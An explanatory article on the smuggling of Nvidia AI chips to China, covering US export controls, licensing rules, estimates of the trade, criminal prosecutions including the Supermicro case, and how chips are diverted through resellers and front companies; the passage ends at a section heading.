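# AI chip smuggling to China and the problem of tracking chips after export

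## What the export controls cover and where they stop

AI chip smuggling means moving advanced American-designed processors into China without the licence that US law requires. Most of the processors are Nvidia's, and companies use them to train and run large AI models. The United States has required a licence to send the most capable ones to China since October 2022, and for most of that time officials have denied applications by default. Chinese demand continued, and buyers outside China began to meet it by ordering chips as if for their own use and then sending them on.

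The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations govern "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

### The chips and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. In practice, it is nearly always a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes these chips from gaming GPUs by their capacity for parallel work, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor) and specialised AI circuits. Nvidia's line runs from the A100 through the H100 and H200 (the Hopper generation) to Blackwell chips such as the B200.

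Manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell build AI chips into servers, computers that typically hold four to eight of them. People usually order, ship and smuggle whole servers rather than single chips. A server is worth a lot for its size. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of the smuggling trade by the research group Epoch AI, lists one allegedly diverted batch of about 10,000 H100s at $250 million, or about $25,000 a chip. At that price, the chips in an eight-chip server are worth about $200,000.

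Developers of the largest models run many thousands of these chips together for weeks to train one model, and then need more to serve it to users, which is why the chips' export is controlled. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the controls' purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier AI needs, for both military and civilian uses. Their effectiveness is disputed. CSIS argues that they delay Chinese developers without decisively blocking them, and points to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that CSIS says built competitive models partly on smuggled hardware. The same example could also support the controls, since a lab that went to the trouble of using smuggled chips presumably needed them.

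Chips differ so much in power that a simple count is misleading, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI measures in dense 8-bit operations per second, roughly the number of low-precision calculations a chip can do each second. The older A100 has a little under a third of an H100's capacity, so 400 A100s make 126 H100e. A newer B200 counts for more than one H100e, and about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, make about 141,000 H100e. The unit measures only calculation speed, so an H200, which calculates as fast as an H100, counts as one H100e even though its larger and faster memory makes it the better chip.

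### How a licence works

The exporter, not the customer, applies to BIS for a license. The application identifies the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and for AI chips bound for China it now also includes a long set of certifications. BIS and the other reviewing agencies approve or refuse it under a published policy for each kind of goods and destination. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means officials weigh the application on its facts.

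The EAR continue to apply to goods after they leave the United States. Shipping a controlled chip from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and handing it to someone else in the same country is an in-country transfer. Either can require its own licence. The rules also cover some chips that have never been in the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies the EAR to goods made abroad using certain American technology, which can include the processors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia.

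Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination, who owns the buyer and how the goods will be used. A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country counts as Chinese for this purpose. Some restrictions also depend on the seller's "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, of where the goods would end up. The EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape these restrictions by ignoring warning signs. A seller is in a much stronger position if the customer deceived it convincingly, so the customer's paperwork matters a great deal in this trade.

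### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, together with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. These remain the foundation of the system. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and widened their scope. It is also still in force, with later amendments.

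Nvidia designed a weaker Hopper chip, the H20, to fit within the limits. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count, when the Commerce Department halted sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20 too. Three months later, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, but the trade did not return. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that July over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which the company denied, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself.

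The only attempt at a worldwide system was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025 under the outgoing Biden administration. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and added controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers that training produces). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

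The rescinding rule, the latest in the series, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for large-scale remote use of chips by Chinese companies. It also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. BIS said it added the five countries because of the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to an unauthorised place or user.

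### What may now be sold to China

The largest loosening of the controls was for the H200. President Trump cleared its sale to China in December 2025, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into regulation by moving the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

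A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores just under 16,000 and the B200 more than twice that. Blackwell chips of the B200's class remain under the presumption of denial.

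The exporter must then certify a good deal:

- Sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity that those customers need.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, secure the site and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant also lists remote users who are based in, or whose parent company is based in, China or any of seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.
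- An independent American laboratory will test the chips before export to confirm that they perform as the application describes. It may test a sample from each batch.

The tests must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country on their way to China, and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they do. The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licences for re-exports, for transfers from one holder to another inside China, and for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

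Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) describes a House hearing at which members and expert witnesses warned that more American chips would strengthen China's AI and its military. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already introduced a bill to let Congress review and potentially block licences for such sales.

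Companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to committee figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But in July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

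Beijing caused much of the delay. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under China's own import licences. Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Kress gave no reason. The same article repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because even at $25,000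 a chip, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000, and hardly any had shipped before July. Either most of the Hong Kong stock does not yet appear in Nvidia's sales or the reported number is too high. The licensing policy has not changed, so a seller can still apply to send H200-class chips to China.

### Smuggling and the other sources of computing power

Smuggling, the physical movement of controlled chips into China in breach of the EAR, is only one of several ways Chinese companies get computing power. Accounts of the subject sometimes confuse these sources. CSIS, for instance, cites an estimate that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. That figure probably counts ordinary trade as smuggling, because Nvidia made its downgraded chips to sell to China lawfully. Epoch AI's figure for H20 imports is 220,000 H100e,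 which would be about 1.3 million chips, all of them legal, based on the estimate that an H20 has about a sixth of an H200's power.

China's legal imports are the H20s it bought before April 2025, when they needed no licence, and the H200s it has since imported under licence.

A third source is domestic production, led by Huawei's Ascend chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the January policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The memo also describes the H200 as ahead of the Ascend series in software, networking between chips and energy efficiency. Beijing nonetheless favours Chinese chips and has reportedly tied some import approvals to minimum purchases of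 them. Some of Huawei's supply may also have depended on evading the controls. CSIS reports an allegation that the company obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, which pose as the final customer to hide the real one.

The last source is renting, which involves no import. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a data centre in Malaysia, say, or the United States, and send its work there over the internet. For years this was generally lawful. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting and smuggling can substitute for each other. Tang and Tran warn that if remote access gets harder while chips remain obtainable, firms that would have rented may buy hardware instead, some of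 it on the grey market.

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal under Chinese law, so resellers in China can look for customers without much fear of the local authorities. Such sales may well breach the EAR, but American officials have little means of enforcing it in China.

### The gap between the sale and the chip

The main weakness of the controls is that they govern a sale, while the harm they aim to prevent depends on where the chip is afterwards. Even the H200 rule, with its many conditions, relies mostly on checks before shipment and on the buyer's assurances. A laboratory can confirm how fast a chip is, but not where it will be a year later. Tang and Tran expect the conditions to be difficult to audit once the chips are in China, because a buyer can redirect them after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. The gap has been wider for chips sold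 elsewhere in Asia. Until 19 November 2026, a seller could generally ship AI servers to a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, provided that the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the seller had no reason to think the servers were going further. Sending them on to China was an offence, but nobody, including the seller, the buyer and BIS, had a duty to find out whether it had happened.

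## How the trade grew from 2022 to 2026

The trade began almost as soon as the controls did and stayed small for about a year. In June 2023, Reuters reporters found vendors in Huaqiangbei, the electronics district of Shenzhen, offering A100s for about $20,000 each, roughly double the usual price. A vendor could get a few at a time. Some bought surplus stock after Nvidia's large shipments to American firms, and others imported through companies registered in India, Taiwan or Singapore.

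In January 2024, Reuters reviewed Chinese public tenders and found that universities, research institutes and military units had bought restricted chips in small batches since the ban. Tsinghua University had bought about 80 A100s, and the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought six. Travellers brought some chips into China in their luggage. A Chinese student told the Wall Street Journal that he flew home from Singapore in the autumn of 2023 with six Nvidia chips in his suitcase and earned $100 for each.

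Even 80 chips are far too few to train a large model, but the big Chinese companies did not yet need smugglers. Nvidia was still legally selling them the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips.

### The forecast of October 2023

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, with a 95 per cent interval of 25 to 5,000. A leading AI company at the time had tens of thousands of chips.

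They expected the trade to grow. BIS had set the controls at a fixed level of performance, so each new generation of Nvidia chips would widen the gap between what Chinese companies could legally buy and what everyone else could. Chinese buyers would also pay more as AI systems became more useful. Any cut in the legal supply would push more of them towards smugglers.

Grunewald and Aird described two ways smugglers could operate on a larger scale. They could set up many shell companies in several countries, each placing small orders with distributors. Or they could set up a few cloud companies with real customers, which would order in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers and send a large share of the chips to China. The rough estimates for 2025 were 1,500 chips by the first method and 14,000 by the second. Smuggling costs would reduce the computing power a buyer got per dollar by about 3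 per cent with bulk orders, compared with 20 per cent with shell companies.

The report's overall estimate for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with an interval from 150 to 200,000. This estimate was based on the assumptions that people with ties to the Chinese state would try to smuggle chips on a large scale and that the United States would take no new measures against them. The interval is too wide for the estimate to be much use as a measure of quantity. The report was more useful on causes and routes. Its list of ten likely transit countries included Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which appear repeatedly in the later prosecutions.

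The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, that a man from Atlanta allegedly placed in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. Of those servers, 600 held controlled chips, which at four to eight chips per server makes 2,400 to 4,800 chips, several times what Grunewald and Aird thought was reaching China in the whole year. The deal fell through, so it does not contradict their estimate, but if the allegation is true, someone was attempting large-scale smuggling earlier than the market stalls suggested.

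### Distributors and whole servers in 2024

Later in October 2023, BIS extended the controls to the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Aird note that Chinese technology companies had recently ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips adapted to the Chinese market. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at the calculations that dominate training. Chinese developers therefore had a stronger reason to look for H100s just as the largest models were requiring more of them.

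In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising what they claimed were restricted Nvidia chips. It contacted 25 of them, and many said they could supply dozens of chips a month. The number of advertisements is a weak measure of the trade, since several sellers may be offering the same stock and some may have none. But sellers who advertise openly are not very worried about being caught, which fits the absence of any Chinese law against such sales.

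A month later the New York Times reported on larger deals. Its reporters interviewed more than 85 officials, executives and analysts, reviewed corporate records, and visited companies in Beijing, Kunshan and Shenzhen. Representatives of 11 companies said they sold or transported banned Nvidia chips. One businessman in Shenzhen described shipping servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed reporters photographs and a message from his supplier arranging the delivery in April 2024 for $103 million.

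That is roughly $50,000 a chip, about twice Epoch AI's figure for diverted H100s, although the price includes the rest of the server. The photographs and message don't prove delivery, and the trader may have exaggerated to the reporter. If the account is accurate, this one shipment carried more chips than Grunewald and Aird's best guess for all of 2023.

### The rush for Blackwell chips in 2025

Three things then pushed demand up within a few months. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 set off a rush among Chinese companies to run its models, which requires chips even after training. Servers with Blackwell chips became available in large numbers outside China. And in April, Chinese companies lost access to the H20, the best Nvidia chip they could still buy legally.

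In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months or so after the H20 restriction. Its reporters examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals. This is better evidence than the advertisements and interviews of 2024 because contracts record an agreed price and quantity. But the newspaper reconstructed the trade from the documents it could get, and its figure covers only the months after the restriction, so the figure cannot be used to separate the effect of losing the H20 from the effect of the Blackwell chips' arrival.

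The B200 was the chip most in demand. Sellers asked up to 3.5 million yuan (about $490,000) for a rack of eight, about 50% more than the American price. In 2023, vendors had been charging double the American price. The comparison is loose because the two figures concern different goods and buyers, but one would expect the mark-up to fall if smugglers were buying in bulk and competing with one another. If the whole $1 billion had been spent on B200s at that price, it would have bought about 16,000, three times Grunewald and Aird's central estimate for the year.

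Looser licensing of H200-class chips from January 2026 should have reduced the reward for smuggling older models, but not for smuggling Blackwell chips. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, and allege that 74 of them entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

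### The prosecutions

At least seven prosecutions for diverting AI chips had become public by December 2026, in addition to the Super Micro case, which is the largest. The entries below are allegations except where someone has pleaded guilty.

| Case and date | Accused | Chips | Value | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case, February 2025 | Two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen | Servers that may have held Nvidia chips | About $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, final destination unclear | Fraud charges filed |
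| ALX Solutions (California), August 2025 | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | Nvidia AI chips | Tens of millions of dollars | Through Singapore and Malaysia | A guilty plea in January 2026 and a sentence of a year and a day in June, apparently in this case |
| Hao Global (Texas), October to December 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu and his company; Benlin Yuan; Fanyue Gong | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s, including attempts | At least $160 million | From US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025; charges against Yuan and Gong |
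| Janford Realtor (Florida), November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | Through Malaysia and Thailand | A Tampa man pleaded guilty, December 2026 |
| Northern Georgia, March 2026 | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | 600 servers with controlled chips, then 500 more | About $170 million for the first order | Through Thailand | Criminal complaints; neither order completed |
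| Keelung (Taiwan), August 2026 | Nine people | 130 servers with B300s, 74 of which allegedly reached China | – | Into China | Indictment |
| Earthmade Computer (California), October 2026 | Greg Lui | Servers with A100s, H100s and gaming GPUs | More than $300 million | Through Malaysia and Singapore | Indictment and arrest |

The trade is older than the dates of the charges suggest. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method of locating chips, reports that the alleged exports in the ALX case ran from October 2022, the month the controls began, to July 2025. The alleged Georgia conspiracy began in May 2023 and the alleged Florida one in September 2023. Most such investigations take years to develop, according to a defence lawyer cited by Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. The cases brought since 2025 therefore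 largely concern conduct between 2022 and 2025, and much of the smuggling in 2026 may not reach court until the end of the decade.

The Houston case is the best established of the larger cases because its main figure has admitted his part. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They received more than $50 million by wire from China. CyberScoop, which obtained court papers in the case, puts the number of chips at more than 7,000, or about $23,000 each. That count is again higher than Grunewald and Aird's central estimate for all of 2025. The local US attorney called the business "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", as quoted in Dennis (2026),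 *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*.

Prosecutors charged two other men, Gong and Yuan, in the same investigation. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", before export. Yuan runs the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company and allegedly helped organise inspections of the relabelled goods. Covering Katy News reported that Hsu had agreed to cooperate with the authorities and was due to be sentenced in February 2026, facing up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export violations.

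The Florida defendants allegedly operated on a much smaller scale. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Ho and Li controlled Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a property deal, and used it to buy chips from Raymond's electronics business in Alabama. Two shipments carried 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and officers stopped two more. Axelbank (2026) reported on 8 December, in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, that a Tampa man who had used the fake property office to smuggle chips had pleaded guilty.

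In the Georgia case, the sellers' checks worked, according to the prosecutors' account. English had certified that the servers were not destined for China and had paid more than $20 million towards the first order. In January 2024 he asked the server company to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about its compliance review. Its staff noticed that Zheng's firm was in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the supposed Thai buyer was to be copied in. The chipmaker then could not verify the Thai customer, and the order failed. A second order in April, under another Thai company's name, also failed.

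The three men's messages also show that profit drew people into the trade. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted an appeal for new partners, citing "millions of dollars in profits per order". Zheng replied within half an hour: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." The maximum penalty of 20 years in prison for each violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, might deter traders despite such profits, but the one known sentence is far lighter.

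In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest of Geng and Yang, both 28, in the ALX case, on a complaint that they had knowingly exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars. The department said investigators had searched ALX's office and found messages on the defendants' phones about shipping chips through Malaysia to evade export controls. In January 2026, in what appears to be the same case, a Chinese citizen living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). The defendant was sentenced in June to a year and a day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

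Lui's arrest on 1 October 2026 brought the largest American allegation outside the Super Micro case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Most of the other cases appear to involve private traders working for profit, whereas Grunewald and Aird had tied large-scale smuggling to people with state connections. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the servers in Lui's case held gaming GPUs (RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s) as well as A100s and H100s, so the $300 million is not all data-centre hardware.

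In the Singapore case, prosecutors instead charged the three men with deceiving the suppliers, Dell and Supermicro, about who would use the servers. Singapore can prosecute a lie told to a seller on its territory without enforcing American export controls or proving that the servers ended up in China.

Dennis calculates a total of roughly $974 million for four American cases, including the Super Micro one. The total is hard to interpret because it combines the value of goods in three cases with wire payments in the fourth, and the Houston figure includes chips that Hsu only attempted to export.

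### The allegations about DeepSeek

American officials and executives have named DeepSeek more often than any other company as a buyer of smuggled chips. In its paper on V3, the model behind its January 2025 success, DeepSeek says it trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could legally sell those chips to China until October 2023.

That same January, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He offered no evidence. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also estimated about 50,000, but counted all of DeepSeek's Hopper chips, including H800s and H20s. People have often repeated the number as a count of smuggled chips, but SemiAnalysis's estimate does not support that.

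In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that its own review found DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources said companies had installed servers in data centres abroad and later taken them apart to ship to China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a site in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government had obtained this information.

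These claims have become more specific but no easier to check. The later ones all come from people whose names and evidence are not public, and officials who favour strict controls have an interest in attributing DeepSeek's progress to smuggling. Still, the claim about Inner Mongolia, if true, would be hard to explain innocently. Someone counting Hopper chips could confuse an H100 with an H800, but there has been no lawful way to bring a B200-class chip into mainland China.

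### Nvidia's denials

For most of this period Nvidia said that diversion was not happening, or not on a significant scale. The AI company Anthropic had cited smuggling stories in arguing for stricter controls, including one about graphics cards packed with live lobsters, and on 1 May 2025 Nvidia dismissed them as "tall tales". Later that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and so could not be carried away in a backpack.

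Evidence from those months contradicts Huang. He spoke in the middle of a quarter for which the Financial Times later counted $1 billion of smuggled chips. Hsu has admitted to shipments that continued until that May, and Singapore had filed its charges in February. The weight of the machines did not prevent smuggling, because smugglers mostly moved smaller eight-chip servers and sent them as freight.

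Huang may have meant only that Nvidia itself had found no completed diversion. But the company evidently knew that people were trying to divert chips. In the Georgia case, the chipmaker that failed to verify the Thai customer in February 2024 was almost certainly Nvidia, since Gerut identifies the ordered chips as Nvidia's.

After the Financial Times report in July 2025, Nvidia changed its argument, saying that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition because it provides service and support only for authorised ones. It called the December report about dismantled data centres far-fetched but promised to pursue any tip. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" and that Nvidia's own due diligence had led to prosecutions. But buyers who offered 50% more than the American price for a B200 rack evidently thought smuggling was worthwhile.

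Huang dropped his denial before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, telling its chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia was looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had smuggled chips, and had so far found no proof. The Justice Department is also investigating.

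## How a diversion works, step by step

At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Jensen Huang said diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The explanation suits Nvidia, but it fairly describes how the company sells most of its chips. A chip can lawfully change hands three or four times before anyone switches it on, and smugglers obtain chips by posing as one of the buyers.

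### The lawful supply chain

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and most of them go to companies that build servers. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build to a customer's design, while Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. Some servers go straight to the company that will use them. Others pass through a wholesale distributor, such as Ingram Micro or TD Synnex, and then a reseller, which finds the customer and often installs the machine.

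There are four main routes from Nvidia to the user:

| Route | Typical user | Who deals with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia agrees the sale itself, and a contract manufacturer builds the servers | The largest cloud and AI companies | Nvidia |
| A server maker sells to the user | Smaller cloud companies, large businesses | The server maker |
| A server maker sells through a distributor and a reseller | Universities, ordinary businesses | The reseller |
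| A distributor and a reseller supply separate chips on cards, which someone else fits into a computer | Laboratories, small firms | The reseller |

Posing as one of Nvidia's direct customers is hard. Few companies buy tens of thousands of chips at a time, Nvidia knows them well, and its engineers often help plan their data centres. A small reseller, by contrast, may know little more about a buyer than what is on the purchase order. It rarely has a compliance department, and an order for a few servers at $200,000 or more each could be its largest of the year.

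Server makers employ compliance staff, and in the Georgia case they helped stop an order. But many of the makers' customers are mid-sized cloud companies that are only a few years old, so a large order from an unfamiliar company is not unusual. The server makers' salespeople also have an incentive to get these orders approved.

The known cases follow this pattern. The Florida defendants allegedly bought from a small electronics business in Alabama. The men charged in Singapore allegedly lied to Dell and Supermicro, and the Georgia defendants tried to buy from a server company. None of the American prosecutions so far appears to be based on a direct sale by Nvidia. This is only weak evidence that chips sold directly are not diverted, since investigators may have looked more closely at small traders.

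Some of the transactions at the end of the chain are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 per shipment, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These chips were part of much larger contracts with sellers that had no credentials. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so both figures are minimums.

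### Four stages of smuggling

In April 2024 CSIS published an attempt to describe the whole process. Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, divided it into four stages:

1. Initial procurement, in which someone buys the chips under a false or incomplete account of who they are for.
2. Evasion of customs controls, in which the goods get past the officials who check exports and imports.
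3. Port exit, when goods leaving a port can be diverted from the declared destination.
4. Transshipment, in which the goods travel on through another country to the real buyer.

Harithas identified 11 tactics across these stages and argued that smuggling was probably more common than people suspected, because analysts had looked at each tactic separately. Smugglers combine tactics, and a false buyer with a real office, plausible paperwork and a willing freight company is much harder to catch than a false buyer alone.

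The larger cases that later became public support Harithas's view that people were underestimating the trade. But the four stages describe a single consignment better than a long-running business. A smuggler who wants to buy from the same supplier again also has to keep the supplier, and sometimes the government, convinced that the earlier chips are still where they should be. The defendants in the largest American case allegedly put much of their effort into this.

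### The orders from Company-1

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Supermicro, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges. What follows is the prosecutors' account.

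The alleged scheme began with brokers who worked with Liaw and Chang and had Chinese customers who wanted Nvidia servers. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order the servers from Supermicro as if for the company's own use. The servers held H100s, H200s and B200s.

In most smuggling cases, a front company deceives the seller. Here, two senior people at the seller, Supermicro, allegedly directed the front company, Company-1, and they were well placed to know what the compliance staff would ask. According to prosecutors, the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents and messages presenting Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve an allocation of servers to it.

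Company-1's purchases from Supermicro grew quickly. In the financial year ending June 2024, it was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer, accounting for $99.7 million in sales (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). Prosecutors say it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, so it must have spent around $2.4 billion of that in the eighteen months after June 2024.

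Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and many reports give that figure as the value of the chips smuggled. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of the servers went to China, but they don't say that all of them did. The only diverted amount they specify is at least $510 million, which covers just a few weeks in 2025.

### From the factory to China

Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Up to that point, their route more or less matched the paperwork. Shipments like these generally needed no licence at the time, so customs officers had little reason to stop them.

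The illegal shipment began at Company-1. With the defendants' advice, Company-1 allegedly had a freight company move the servers from Supermicro's packaging into unmarked boxes, which then went to China. Nobody had a licence for this re-export of controlled goods. Prosecutors say the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives used encrypted messaging apps to agree on how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

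Harithas had proposed that sellers use only approved freight companies, which would report to BIS any shipment that did not arrive on time. That might catch goods that disappear on the way to the declared buyer. It would probably not have caught these servers, because Company-1 did receive them. To catch them, the reporting duty would have had to cover the buyer's later shipments.

The defendants in the largest known diversion appear to have followed export policy closely and timed their shipments around it. In January 2025 Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" He was apparently referring to the AI Diffusion Rule, which companies were due to start complying with in mid-May. A few days later he allegedly offered to ship an order of B200s by February.

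Between late April and mid-May, according to prosecutors, at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China through Company-1. That is about $170 million a week, roughly seven times Company-1's average weekly purchases over the two years. BIS dropped the rule in May before it took effect, but the prospect of it may have sped up the smuggling it was meant to prevent. However, prosecutors chose which messages to quote, and the rush may have had other causes, such as B200 servers becoming available in quantity.

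If the allegation is true, one company's shipments over about three weeks came to half the $1 billion that the Financial Times counted for roughly the three months after the H20 restriction.

### The false leases and the "friendly" auditor

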